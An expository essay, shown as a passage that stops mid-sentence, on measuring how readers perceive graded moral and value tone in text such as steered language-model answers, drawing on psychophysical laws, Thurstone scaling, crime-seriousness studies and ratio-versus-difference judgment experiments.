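# How people perceive graded differences in the moral and value tone of text

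## The question and the tools for measuring perceived intensity

Psychophysics is the study of how the strength of a stimulus relates to how strong it seems, such as how much louder a sound seems when its energy doubles. The same kind of question arises for text, because developers can adjust how strongly a language model's writing expresses a value such as honesty. Anyone who sets or labels such a control needs to know whether readers see its steps as equal.

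Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave a note after denting a parked car when nobody was looking. The model answers four times, with honesty set to 2, 4, 6 and 8. At 2, it lists the practical pros and cons and mentions that the owner would appreciate a note. At 4, it recommends leaving the note, and at 6 it adds that driving off would be unfair to the owner. At 8, it condemns driving off and says no inconvenience could excuse it. The honesty setting rises by two each time, but the tone may not change evenly. One reader might find the four answers evenly spaced, another might find the last two nearly alike, and a third might see only two kinds of answer, advice and condemnation.

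Value tone here means how strongly a text seems to readers to endorse or reject a moral or other value. It depends partly on the reader, so two people can judge the same text differently. The steering coefficient is an adjustable number that sets how far steering shifts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes before producing the next word) in a chosen direction.

### From the coefficient to the reported number

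The coefficient affects a study's results in three steps. It changes the text, the text makes an impression on a reader, and the reader turns that impression into a number or label. Psychologists describe two of these steps with functions. The psychophysical function relates the size of a stimulus to the strength of the impression it makes, and the judgment function relates that impression to the number or label the rater reports.

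A rating curve can bend because of how the model writes, how readers perceive the text, or how raters use the scale. The model may write the same sentence at levels 2 and 3 and switch to a harsher one at level 4. A reader may feel little difference between "wrong" and "deeply wrong". A rater who has already given one answer a 6 out of 7 can go only one point higher, however much stronger the next answer seems. Any of these can flatten the curve at the top, and the curve alone does not show which one did.

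Curtis, Attneave and Harrington studied this problem with lifted weights in *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment* (1968). They assumed that perceived heaviness grows as the weight raised to a power k, and that the reported number grows as perceived heaviness raised to a power m, so the reported number grows as the weight raised to the power km. From judgments of single weights, researchers can estimate only the product km. An exponent of 0.5 could arise because perceived heaviness grows more slowly than weight, or because the reported numbers grow more slowly than perceived heaviness.

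Their way out was to ask for judgments of differences as well. If a person compares weights φ₁ and φ₂ by subtracting one impression from the other, the reported number is

J = a(φ₁ᵏ − φ₂ᵏ)ᵐ

Here k applies before the subtraction and m after it, so the two exponents can be estimated separately. Ten students judged the difference within each of the 28 pairs formed from eight weights between 10 and 310 grams, and then judged each weight on its own. The pooled difference judgments gave k = 0.645 and m = 1.141. Their product, 0.736, is close to the exponent of 0.746 from the judgments of single weights.

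The individual results matter more for text. Across the ten people, k ranged from about 0.48 to 0.79 and m from 0.71 to 1.92, so most of the disagreement seems to have come from how people used numbers, not from how heavy the weights felt. If readers of value tone are similar, two people who rate the same answer 4 and 6 may have had much the same impression of it. This extrapolates from ten people judging weights, and separating k from m depends on the assumptions that people do subtract and that both curves are power functions.

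Steered text also adds a step that the weights did not have, from the coefficient to the text. A value in grams describes the stimulus directly, whereas the coefficient describes a change made to the model before it generates the text. An experimenter can avoid this step by fixing a set of texts and studying only how readers form impressions of them and turn those impressions into numbers, but the result then applies to those texts and not to the coefficient.

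### The candidate laws

Write R for the size of the stimulus and S for the strength of the impression. The simplest possibility is a linear law:

S = a + bR

Equal steps in R then give equal steps in S, wherever on the scale they fall.

Weber's law, named after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber, concerns something else, the smallest change ΔR that a person can detect:

ΔR / R = k

Someone who can only just tell 105 grams from 100 should, under this law, only just tell 210 from 200. Gustav Fechner, Weber's student, proposed a law about the impression itself:

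S = K log R

Under Fechner's law equal ratios in the stimulus give equal steps in the impression, so each doubling adds the same amount.

Weber's law and Fechner's law are distinct, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, though many writers combine them as the "Weber–Fechner law". Weber's law relates the stimulus to how often people confuse two stimuli, without reference to sensation. Fechner's law relates the stimulus to the impression it makes. An observer who never made an error could still obey Fechner's law, but there would be no confusions for Weber's law to describe.

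Deriving a logarithmic law from Weber's law requires the extra assumption that every just detectable change adds the same amount c to the impression S. Then S rises by c whenever the stimulus R rises by kR, the slope of the curve is c/(kR), and integration gives a logarithm. Textbooks often credit Fechner with this argument, although Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that neither of the two derivations in his *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) uses it. Without that assumption, poor discrimination between strongly worded answers would not establish that the impression grows logarithmically with the strength of the wording.

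The main rival to the logarithm is the power law of the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens:

S = aRⁿ

Under the power law, equal ratios in the stimulus give equal ratios in the impression. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, reported exponents from about 0.3, for loudness and brightness, to about 3.5, for electric current through the fingers. Doubling the stimulus raises the impression by about 23% at the lowest exponent and multiplies it by about eleven at the highest. An exponent of 1 gives a linear law, and RIT's teaching page *Stevens' Power Law* uses perceived line length as the standard example. The page also describes the usual graphical check, which is to plot the data on two logarithmic axes, where a power law becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

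The last candidate is a step function, in which the impression stays at one level while R is below a threshold t and at another level when R is at t or above. Several thresholds make a staircase, which would fit readers who strictly sort texts into a few categories. A milder version is categorical perception, in which people tell apart two items on opposite sides of a boundary more easily than two items that are just as far apart but on the same side.

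The laws give different predictions for the same four settings. The table shows their predictions for the doubling series 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the evenly spaced series 2, 4, 6 and 8, with every constant set to its simplest value.

| Law | Impressions at 1, 2, 4, 8 | Steps | Impressions at 2, 4, 6, 8 | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, S = R | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
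| Logarithmic, S = log₂ R | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2.58, 3 | 1, 0.58, 0.42 |
| Power, S = R^0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | 0.41, 0.59, 0.83 | 1.41, 2, 2.45, 2.83 | 0.59, 0.45, 0.38 |
| Threshold at 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

On the evenly spaced settings the logarithm and the power law both give shrinking steps, so a study that finds diminishing returns there has ruled out a straight line and not much else. The doubling series is more informative: the logarithm gives equal steps and the power law gives growing ones. (With an exponent close to zero the two become hard to tell apart even then.)

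Averaging across readers can also make categorical perception look gradual. Suppose each reader's impression jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold, which is at intensity 1.5 for a quarter of readers, 3 for half and 6 for the remaining quarter. The mean impressions at intensities 1, 2, 4 and 8 are then 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, a gradual rise that no individual reader experienced. To tell gradual from categorical perception, researchers need several judgments from each person.

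### Ways of asking

Category rating is the most familiar method. Raters place each item on a bounded scale, such as 1 to 7, whose points are labeled with numbers or adjectives. The method is quick, but the raters' categories may not be equally wide. Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, attributed this to people discriminating less well toward the top of a scale such as loudness, which makes their categories wider there. If the ratings are plotted against the magnitudes people report when they can use any number, the curve therefore flattens toward the top.

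Stevens found that bend in ratings of how much of something there is, such as loudness, heaviness and duration. Ratings of what kind or where, such as pitch and position, could come out straight. It is not obvious which group value tone belongs to. Going from mild to firm approval of honesty looks like a change in how much, while going from advice to condemnation could be a change in kind. If value tone behaves like loudness, a 7-point rating will understate the differences among strongly worded texts, even when readers feel them clearly.

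In magnitude estimation, raters assign numbers in proportion to perceived strength. The experimenter may present one item as a benchmark and call it 10, so that an item that seems twice as strong gets 20, or may let raters pick their own starting number. The numbers have no upper limit, so ratings can't bunch up at a ceiling, but one eccentric rater can stray very far from the rest, which is why Stevens advised experimenters to use medians. The method is harder to apply to value tone because tone runs from rejection through neutrality to endorsement. A rater can judge that one text favours honesty twice as strongly as another, but such a ratio is meaningless if either text is neutral.

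Paired comparison asks for less. The rater sees two items and says which has more of the quality, and the experimenter works out the spacing from how often people choose each. The model behind this comes from Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). The same item does not make exactly the same impression each time, so its impressions scatter around a typical position, the item's scale value. When two items lie close together the scatters overlap and raters sometimes reverse the order. When the items lie far apart reversals are rare. In the simplest version of the model all items scatter equally and independently, and

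S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

Here x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve with an area to its left equal to the proportion of raters who chose item 1. The factor is √2 because the difference between two independent quantities with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of √2. If 76% of raters say that answer A endorses honesty more strongly than answer B, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the answers lie one unit apart. The answers share a position if the figure is 50%, but at 100% the formula gives no finite distance, so the method works only with items close enough that raters sometimes disagree.

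*Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) shows how the assumption of equal scatter can fail. Two handwriting specimens, B and C, have the same scale value, higher than A's, but judges disagree far more about C. Judges might then prefer B to A in 90 or 95% of comparisons, but C to A in only 70 or 80%, even though both are equally far from A. Thurstone doubted that specimens of English composition would be uniform enough for the simple version of the formula. Model answers have the same problem, because a blunt condemnation probably leaves readers less room to disagree than a hedged recommendation does, and that difference in clarity would wrongly appear in the results as a difference in distance.

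Pooling raters adds the assumption that their impressions form a single normal distribution. Thurstone thought this was safe as long as prejudice for or against particular elements did not split the group. Such prejudice is a small worry for handwriting but a serious one for value tone, since readers who hold a value may place the same sentence quite differently from readers who reject it.

The wording of the question can also affect the measured spacing between items, though it has much less effect on their order. Thurstone's 1952 lecture *The Measurement of Value* describes a master's thesis in which five groups judged the same pairs of nationalities but were asked different questions, such as whom they would rather associate with or have as a fellow student. The proportions differed a good deal between groups, but the rank order hardly changed.

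Pair choices can also be used to measure the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that raters detect at a fixed rate, commonly 75% correct in a two-way choice. For a steering control, the experimenter could count a choice as correct when the rater picks the answer written at the higher coefficient, then find the gap between coefficients at which raters are correct 75% of the time. That gap would be the finest step worth having on the control. It would apply only to the model, value and set of requests tested.

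Fechner wrote in *Über die psychischen Massprincipien und das Weber'sche Gesetz* (1887) that measurement needs equal parts, any of which can serve as the unit. Stevens objected that just noticeable differences are not equal, so they cannot serve as units of perceived intensity. He measured loudness in sones, where a sound of 2 sones seems twice as loud as a sound of 1. Listeners confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1.0 and 1.5 sones, though the difference in perceived loudness is twice as large for the first pair. If strongly moral texts behave like loud tones, readers could often confuse two of them and still perceive a larger difference between them than between two mild texts that they never confuse.

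### Linear in what?

Every formula above that contains R requires R to have a physical magnitude. Loudness meets this condition because an instrument can measure the sound without asking anyone how loud it seems. Value tone does not, because a text has a length but no quantity of honesty that an instrument could measure independently of readers. Thurstone wrote that physical measurement cannot represent the intensities of human values, and noted that Fechner's law applies only where a stimulus has both a physical magnitude and a felt intensity.

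The steering coefficient looks like a substitute because it is a number and the experimenter controls it. But its scale is a convention. Suppose readers' impressions follow S = K log₂ c, where c is the coefficient. Now relabel the control with u = log₂ c, so that the settings 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 0, 1, 2 and 3. The law becomes

S = Ku

which is a straight line. The model, the texts and the readers are all the same as before, and only the labels on the dial have changed. A square-root curve straightens just as easily with the label √c. In general any steadily rising curve S = f(c) turns into a straight line once the dial shows f(c).

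The choice of unit also affects how results for loudness look. The decibel is a logarithmic unit, so an impression that is logarithmic in sound energy is linear in decibels. Stevens's exponent of 0.3 for energy becomes 0.6 for sound pressure, because energy is proportional to the square of pressure. Physics fixes these conversions, so two laboratories using different units can translate their results exactly and see whether they agree, whereas two teams that steer different models in different directions have no way to convert between their scales.

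Narens and Mausfeld (1992) used temperature to show how a convention can be mistaken for a finding. In Celsius, the ratio of 20 degrees to 10 equals the ratio of 40 to 20. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68, 50, 104 and 68, and the two ratios differ, so the equality comes from the Celsius scale rather than the temperatures themselves. The claim that readers perceive honesty logarithmically has the same defect if the logarithm disappears when someone renumbers the dial.

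Some findings stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the settings in order. If readers see a clear change between the answers at 2 and 4 but cannot tell those at 4 and 8 apart, renumbering the settings does not alter either result. The rank order of the texts and the proportion of readers who choose one text over another also stay the same. Multiplying every coefficient by a constant does not change the type of curve either. A straight line stays straight, a logarithm shifts up or down, and a power law keeps its exponent.

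A claim that perceived tone is linear must therefore specify what it is linear in. Tone may be linear in the coefficient, which is a useful fact about one control but not a general finding about readers. It may be linear in a value intensity score, a number given to a text for how strongly it supports or opposes a named value, which would show that equal steps in the score match equal steps in readers' impressions. Or category ratings may be linear in the scale values from paired comparison, which would mean that two ways of questioning readers agree about spacing. Any one of these relationships can hold without the others.

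The last comparison needs no physical unit, because both sides come from readers. Thurstone designed the law of comparative judgment to work without one. Similarly, Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, noted that an experimenter can test theories of how people combine two impressions using social stimuli that have no physical values. The experimenter estimates the scale values from the judgments and checks whether one set of values fits the whole pattern of responses.

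## Magnitude estimates of how serious offences are

The wrongness of an offence described in writing can't be measured physically, so psychologists have had to estimate the distances between offences entirely from people's judgments. In 1927, Thurstone did this with 266 students and 19 offences, ranging from vagrancy to murder. The students saw all 171 pairs and picked the more serious offence in each. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone conceded that such work needs "compromises that the psychophysicist would not tolerate". Even so, Trynes (1993) reports in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* that the scale values reproduced the students' choices with only a small error.

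In 1962 Gösta Ekman, a psychologist at the University of Stockholm, compared two methods of scaling moral judgments. These were ratio estimation, in which raters say how many times as strong one item seems as another, and paired comparison, analysed with Case V of Thurstone's model, which assumes that judgments of every item vary equally. The paired-comparison values rose approximately as the logarithm of the ratio-estimation values, so equal distances between items on the paired-comparison scale corresponded to roughly equal ratios between their ratio-estimation values.

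### Sellin and Wolfgang's scale

Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang introduced magnitude estimation to criminology with *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They wanted an index of delinquency that gave more weight to serious offences than to petty ones. Normandeau's *Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal* (1966) reports that nearly 800 police officers, students and juvenile court judges rated 141 descriptions of offences for them. Sellin and Wolfgang collected both category ratings and magnitude estimates, and preferred the estimates because they let the raters, rather than the experimenter, set the range of numbers.

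Trynes quotes the instructions from a later survey in the same tradition. The benchmark is the theft of a bicycle parked in the street, which has a score of 10, and respondents score the other offences in proportion to it. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) describes a national survey that put the same benchmark to 2,550 people aged 14 and over, who scored 13 crimes including a fatal stabbing, heroin trafficking and Medicare fraud. (Moral psychologists still use explicit benchmarks, as in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse*.)

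Researchers usually average magnitude estimates with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If three raters answer 5, 10 and 200, the ordinary mean is about 72 and the geometric mean is about 22, so one very high answer affects the result less.

Sellin and Wolfgang's groups agreed closely on both the order of the offences and the numbers they gave them. Telling raters the offender's age made little difference. In a final round, 105 male students at the University of Pennsylvania judged 15 offences, including five thefts that differed only in the sum stolen. Normandeau then gave similar descriptions to 232 French Canadian students in Montreal. The table shows the geometric means for the five thefts.

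| Value of stolen property | Philadelphia | Montreal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| $20 | 27.8 | 6.6 |
| $50 | 32.3 | 8.2 |
| $1,000 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| $5,000 | 69.1 | 44.0 |

These items involve sums of money, a physical magnitude, so the candidate laws can be compared. A linear law fails badly. In Montreal, going from $20 to $50 adds 1.6 points, while going from $1,000 to $5,000 adds only 15. A logarithmic law fails in the opposite direction. It predicts the same gain for every tenfold increase, but going from $5 to $50 adds 5 points, while the two tenfold increases from $50 to $5,000 add an average of about 18 each.

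A power law fits the scores better. The Montreal scores imply an exponent of about 0.38, so doubling the amount stolen raises the score by about 30%. For Philadelphia the exponent is about 0.17, and doubling the amount raises the score by 12%. On the Philadelphia curve, a theft would have to exceed $400 million to match the score of 449 for a fatal assault, but that amount is too far outside the data for the estimate to be reliable. The Philadelphia scores also lie within about 0.1 of the curve, which is closer than real averages usually come, so they are probably values from a fitted line. The Montreal scores vary around their curve about as much as real averages usually do.

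The two cities also differed across the whole set of offences. On logarithmic axes, their scores fell roughly on a straight line, with a slope of about 0.6 for Philadelphia against Montreal. As Normandeau puts it, when seriousness triples in Philadelphia, it rises about fivefold in Montreal. He took this to mean that concern about seriousness grows faster in Montreal. But a difference in how people use numbers would produce the same slope, and individuals differed greatly in this way in the lifted-weight experiments. Within Montreal, the slope between men's and women's scores was about 1.

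Later replications also found a straight line on logarithmic axes, but its slope was less stable. In *Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada*, Akman, Normandeau and colleagues (1968) collected scores for 14 offences from 2,738 students, judges, police officers and office workers. They concluded that a power function relates the scores of any two populations, and that its exponent approaches 1 as the sample includes more groups.

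In a Norwegian replication published in 1980, male university students in their twenties judged each of 25 offences twice. Their judgments agreed strongly with those from the United States and Canada, and they rated bodily assaults among the most serious acts. However, their scores varied more from one offence to another than the North Americans' did. The order of offences thus seems much more consistent between countries than the size of the gaps between scores.

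Agreement on order also depends on which offences people judge. Almost everyone ranks murder above a parking offence, and such pairs raise the overall correlation. Trynes cites a reanalysis of ratings by 125 white and 75 black residents of the United States. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 across all acts but at only 0.67 among property offences. Four answers to the question about the dented car differ much less than murder and a parking offence do, so the 0.90 figure would be a poor guide to how well readers agree about those answers.

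### Why the scales bend

When category ratings of offences are plotted against magnitude estimates, the curve flattens toward the top, as it does for loudness. Paired-comparison scales plotted the same way also flatten, and their curve is roughly logarithmic. Invented numbers for five offences illustrate both patterns.

| Offence | Magnitude estimate | Category rating, 1 to 7 | Paired-comparison scale value |
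| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 2.4 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 3.5 | 2 |
| D | 80 | 4.8 | 3 |
| E | 160 | 6.5 | 4 |

The magnitude estimates double at every step, while the paired-comparison values rise by one. The category ratings fall in between. Their steps grow a little, from 0.9 to 1.7, while the steps in the magnitude estimates grow from 10 to 80. Sometimes category ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of the magnitude estimates, as they did in Sellin and Wolfgang's data. Sellin and Wolfgang predicted the same result elsewhere, but Normandeau could not test this directly because he had collected only magnitude estimates.

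Stevens (1966), in *A metric for the social consensus*, reviewed studies of this kind and reported the same bend in category ratings. Hardin and Birnbaum (1990), in *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, recount that he also noticed that the ratio between the highest and lowest items in each study tended to be about 30 to 1. A constant ratio could mean that the method measures something real about opinion, or that people spread a preferred range of numbers over whatever items they get.

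The relation between category judgments and magnitude estimates is also curved for things other than offences. Hardin and Birnbaum cite a study in which 1,796 people evaluated 16 occupations by both methods, and the two scales were not linearly related. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) called the disagreement between the methods a long-standing puzzle.

One proposed solution is Case VI, which later writers added to the five cases of Thurstone's law. In this case, the scatter of an item's impressions grows in proportion to their size. Suppose that the magnitude estimates in the table are accurate, so that offences A, B and C make typical impressions of 10, 20 and 40, and that each offence's impressions have a standard deviation of 63% of that size. The average difference between A and B is then 10, with a standard deviation of about 14, so about 76% of choices go to B. Between B and C, both figures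 double, to 20 and about 28, so about 76% of choices go to C.

An experimenter who assumes equal scatter sees 76% for both comparisons and concludes that the two gaps are equal. If both differences had a standard deviation of 14, C would beat B about 92% of the time.

The logarithm follows by the argument that leads from Weber's law to Fechner's, with the size of an impression, M, in place of the physical stimulus. Under Case VI the standard deviation is cM, and Case V treats every unit of scatter as the same distance. The scale value T that Case V assigns therefore obeys

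T₂ − T₁ ≈ (1/c) ln(M₂/M₁)

The result is approximate for large steps because the scatter changes across each step. Ekman had proposed an inner version of Weber's law, in which the just noticeable difference in perceived magnitude grows with that magnitude. According to his obituary in *Psychometrika*, *Gosta Ekman*, a variety of studies confirmed it. Künnapas and Wikström pointed out in 1963 that magnitude estimates, ratio estimates and paired comparisons of occupational prestige all agree if Case VI replaces Case V.

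This shows that the methods can be reconciled, but not that Case VI is true. A run of 76% choices fits evenly spaced impressions with equal scatter just as well as doubling impressions with proportional scatter. If the impressions are evenly spaced, the magnitude estimates would be the distorted scale. Raters' numbers do spread out more for serious offences, but this can happen just because raters use numbers differently. If one rater scores two offences 5 and 50 and another scores them 20 and 200, the gap between the raters grows from 15 to 150, although they agree that one offence is ten times as serious as the other.

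All the methods give similar rankings. Trynes reports that Walker's 1978 study found considerable consistency when the same people used category ratings, magnitude estimates and paired comparisons. This is compatible with the bend, because a curve that always rises doesn't change the order of the offences. Walker's respondents found paired comparisons easiest.

Trynes had 78 students and army personnel in New Zealand compare ten offences, from murder to cannabis use, in pairs. The ranking resembled one from an earlier New Zealand study that used magnitude estimation. But raters were almost unanimous on many pairs, which gives little information about how far apart those offences are in seriousness. When the share of raters choosing one offence over another rises from 50% to 51%, the estimated distance shifts by 0.025 standard deviations, but a rise from 98% to 99% shifts it by 0.272. One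 or two raters can therefore stretch the ends of such a scale considerably.

### Years in prison as a unit

In 1982 three psychologists used magnitude estimation to scale the seriousness of 22 crimes and the severity of the punishments for them. They also had people match their judgments to a second kind of response, a technique known as cross-modality matching. The punishments came from the New York penal code, according to Trynes. Both sets of judgments followed the same function of the length of the prison term D:

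S = aD^0.5

Doubling a prison term therefore multiplies its judged severity by √2, or about 1.41, and a term must be four times as long to seem twice as severe. If one year has a severity of 10, two years have 14.1, four years have 20 and sixteen years have 40. The second year adds 4.1 points and the sixteenth adds 1.3.

Most moral judgments have no measure like D, the length of a prison term. Anyone can check that length without asking how severe it seems, and zero years means no prison. Another laboratory can therefore test the exponent, using either years or months, whereas the scale of a steering coefficient is only a convention. However, raters in a study like this judge prison terms they have read about rather than served, and the exponent reflects both their impressions of severity and how they use numbers.

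For the crimes, the exponent depends on the law as well as on people's impressions, because legislators set the prison term for each offence. Solving the equation for D shows that the term grows as the square of judged seriousness, so a crime that seems twice as serious carries four times the term. A term four times as long seems twice as severe, so the perceived severity of the punishment rises in proportion to the perceived seriousness of the crime. The experimenters concluded that this was true for most of the offences, although Trynes reports that people thought some penalties for crimes against the person too light and some for property crimes too heavy. A state whose sentences rose less steeply could produce a different exponent for the crimes even if people's impressions of them were identical.

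The exponent of 0.5 for years is higher than the exponents for stolen money, perhaps partly because the thefts covered a wide range, from $5 to $5,000. In sensory experiments, wider ranges of stimuli tend to produce lower exponents. All the exponents are below 1, so each equal addition of money or time raises the score by less than the one before. But the exponents differ too much to give a general rate at which moral impressions grow.

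### Matching opinions to lines, lights and sounds

If raters answer only in numbers, a researcher cannot easily separate their opinions from their habits in using numbers. In cross-modality matching, raters express the same opinion through something they can see, hear or feel. They may draw a line, adjust a light or squeeze a handgrip until the length, brightness or force seems to match the strength of their opinion.

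Harlow, Darley and Robinson (1995), in *The Severity of Intermediate Penal Sanctions*, asked 44 people in New Jersey to judge the severity of 32 penalties, including fines, probation, home detention and prison terms of up to five years. Each person chose a number for a $15,000 fine and scored the other penalties in proportion to it. Later they drew a line for the same fine and drew longer or shorter lines for the rest. Participants judged prison highly severe and probation relatively lenient, and there was evidence that they also saw home detention and weekend sentences as somewhat severe.

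Before judging any penalties, the participants gave numbers to nine lines between 3 and 275 millimetres long, using a 50-millimetre line labelled 50 as the reference. They then drew lines to match nine numbers. Researchers can use this calibration to check the penalty judgments. For example, if people's numbers grow in proportion to line length raised to the power 0.9, and they draw a line twice as long for one penalty as for another, their numbers for those penalties should differ by a factor of about 1.87. A large departure would suggest that they use numbers or lines differently when judging punishment.

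Occupational prestige has passed a similar test. Hardin and Birnbaum cite studies in which a physician had roughly 1.7 times the prestige of an engineer, whether people answered with loudness, brightness or numbers. This makes it unlikely that the ratio comes from a quirk of numerals. It does not prove that people feel prestige in ratios. Someone might feel equal steps and turn each one into an equal multiplication, in loudness as well as in numbers, and the answers would still match. (Hardin and Birnbaum themselves doubt the ratios, because in their own experiment the answers changed with the examples in the instructions.)

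### Neutral descriptions of serious acts

Small changes in a description can change these scores substantially. In two of the robbery descriptions, the offender threatens the victim, takes $5 and leaves without hurting anyone. They differ only in whether the offender has a weapon, which raises the score from 52 to 86 in Philadelphia and from 17 to 35 in Montreal. Trynes found a similar effect in a second experiment, in which 51 people used paired comparisons to judge milder and more harmful versions of ten crimes, each described in a sentence or two. The greater harm systematically shifted the crimes' positions on the scale.

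However, these changes alter what happened, not how the writer feels about it. Sellin and Wolfgang built their descriptions from facts that an observer could report, and none of the 15 that Normandeau lists calls an act shameful or excuses it. Value tone can vary while the act stays the same, as when one answer about the dented car recommends leaving a note and another condemns driving off. Tone can also stay neutral however serious the act is, as in a coroner's report on a murder. Readers might judge tone on a curve like the one for seriousness, but an experimenter would have to hold the act fixed and vary the wording to find out.

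The geometric mean, the usual way to average magnitude estimates, is also a poor fit for value tone because value tone has a neutral point. If one rater scores an offence 0, its geometric mean is 0 regardless of the other scores. Trynes notes that researchers had not explained how they dealt with zeros. Zeros may be rare when the items are robberies and killings, but many model answers take no side on a value, and 0 is the natural score for those.

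*Social Psychophysical Measurement* (1986) compared category and magnitude scales for the seriousness of crimes and the importance of values, in two experiments with 292 students. Magnitude scaling was slightly less reliable in both areas and slightly worse at distinguishing items. For the importance of values, the two scales also did not converge as expected. How important a value is to someone differs from how strongly a text endorses it, but the result is a reason not to convert ratings of value tone with a curve that researchers fitted to judgments of crimes.

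## Tests of whether people judge ratios or differences

When a person in a magnitude estimation study calls one offence "twice as serious" as another, they may have perceived a ratio of two to one, as researchers who use the method usually assume. Or they may have perceived only the difference in seriousness, and used "twice" to label a difference of that size.

Whether a researcher assumes that people judge ratios or differences can determine which psychophysical law the data support. In the nineteenth century, the Belgian physicist Plateau gave eight artists a black disk and a white disk and asked them to paint a grey one midway between. The artists worked in different lighting, but their greys were almost identical. Narens (2006) recounts in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* that Plateau took "midway" to mean that the ratio of white to grey equalled the ratio of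 grey to black, and derived a power law from that. If "midway" means equal differences, the same disks support Fechner's logarithmic law. Plateau conceded in a footnote that he had assumed equal ratios because they seemed more reasonable to him.

In 1954, Wendell Garner asked 18 listeners to set the loudness of a sound between those of two others, once to make the two differences in loudness equal and once to make the two ratios equal. If the outer sounds had loudnesses of 1 and 9, the right settings would be 5 for equal differences and 3 for equal ratios. Thirteen of the 18 chose the same setting both times. Warren Torgerson concluded in 1961 that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli, which experimenters then interpret as a ratio or a difference.

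### Two theories and a test

Let s_A and s_B be the scale values of two items. If people do as they are told, their "ratio" answers R and "difference" answers D follow

R = J_R(s_A / s_B)

D = J_D(s_A − s_B)

J_R and J_D are judgment functions, which can have any shape as long as they always rise. This is the two-operation theory. Under the subtractive theory, which Michael Birnbaum and Clairice Veit developed in the 1970s, people subtract whichever question they hear:

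R = J_R(s_A − s_B)

D = J_D(s_A − s_B)

In this theory, J_D is usually close to a straight line and J_R is usually close to an exponential, so R = exp[b(s_A − s_B)] for some constant b.

An experimenter can't decide between the theories by checking whether the "ratio" answers behave like ratios, because

exp[b(s_A − s_B)] = exp(b s_A) / exp(b s_B)

Someone who only subtracts can therefore give answers that fit a ratio model perfectly. The textbook chapter *Psychological Scaling with "Ratios" and "Differences"* (2016) illustrates this with an online survey about the prestige of occupations. The "ratios", such as 4.78 for a physician compared with a factory worker, follow the pattern division predicts, and the "differences" follow the pattern subtraction predicts. Subtraction can account for both patterns, even though people seem to have divided in one task and subtracted in the other.

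The order of the pairs is more informative. *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness* (Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum, 1984) gives the example that 6 − 4 is greater than 2 − 1, but 6/4 is less than 2/1. A person who uses both operations should rank the pair 6 and 4 above the pair 2 and 1 when judging differences, and below it when judging ratios. A person who always subtracts should rank the pairs the same way in both tasks. Uneven use of the number scale doesn't affect this test, as long as people give larger numbers to larger perceived differences or ratios.

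The test works only if both items in the pair vary. If every item x is compared with a fixed benchmark c, x − c and x/c both increase with x, so ranking the pairs by difference or by ratio gives the same order. Crime surveys that compare every offence with the same bicycle theft therefore cannot show whether respondents judge ratios or differences.

### Comparing people by a single adjective

Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, applied the test to likeableness, which is somewhat closer to value tone than heaviness or loudness because it is an evaluation of a person. After an hour of training, 23 students spent two sessions of two hours judging pairs of imaginary people, each described by one adjective, such as "cruel", "thrifty" or "sincere". They judged the "ratio" and the "difference" within each pair, and also compared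 one pair (A and B) with another (C and D) in four ways. The table shows which calculation fitted each set of answers.

| What the students had to judge | Calculation that fitted |
| --- | --- |
| Difference | A − B |
| Ratio | A − B |
| Difference between two differences | (A − B) − (C − D) |
| Ratio of two ratios | (A − B) − (C − D) |
| Difference between two ratios | (A − B) − (C − D) |
| Ratio of two differences | (A − B) / (C − D) |

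On their own, the "ratio" answers seemed to fit a ratio model. The model gave "sincere" a value of 2.67 and "mean" a value of 0.36, which implies that a sincere person is 7.42 times as likeable as a mean one, close to the median answer of 7.50. But the same values failed to predict the "difference" answers. By those values, "sincere" is 1.22 above "excited" (2.67 − 1.45) and "thrifty" is only 1.04 above "mean" (1.40 − 0.36), yet most students judged the difference between "thrifty" and "mean" to be larger. That pair also has the larger ratio, 3.9 against 1.8.

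The students used division only when they compared two differences. Hagerty and Birnbaum suggest this is because differences have a natural zero, since the difference between two equally likeable people is zero. Likeableness itself may have no such point, just as there is no natural place from which to measure how far east a city is. It makes little sense to ask how many times as far east Philadelphia is as Denver, although one distance between cities can be twice another. When Birnbaum and Mellers asked people for "ratios" of easterliness, the answers fitted a ratio model well. However, that model produced differently distorted maps for easterliness and westerliness, while a subtraction model produced a single map that resembled the real one.

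Torgerson noticed that if people have only one way of comparing two items, the order of the pairs can't show whether they subtract or divide, because taking logarithms turns division into subtraction. Asking people to judge the ratio of two differences helps narrow the choice. A division model can still fit their answers, but it needs a more complicated formula with two different scales for the same adjectives. Hagerty and Birnbaum preferred subtraction because it is simpler. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that an adjective keeps the same scale value in every task.

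### Nine experiments and a contrary result

In 1980 Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments in which people had judged both "ratios" and "differences". They covered lifted weights, loudness, pitch (twice), the darkness of dot patterns and of grey papers, the likeableness of adjectives, and how far east or west American cities lie. The rival was a version of the two-operation theory that does not take people's numbers at face value:

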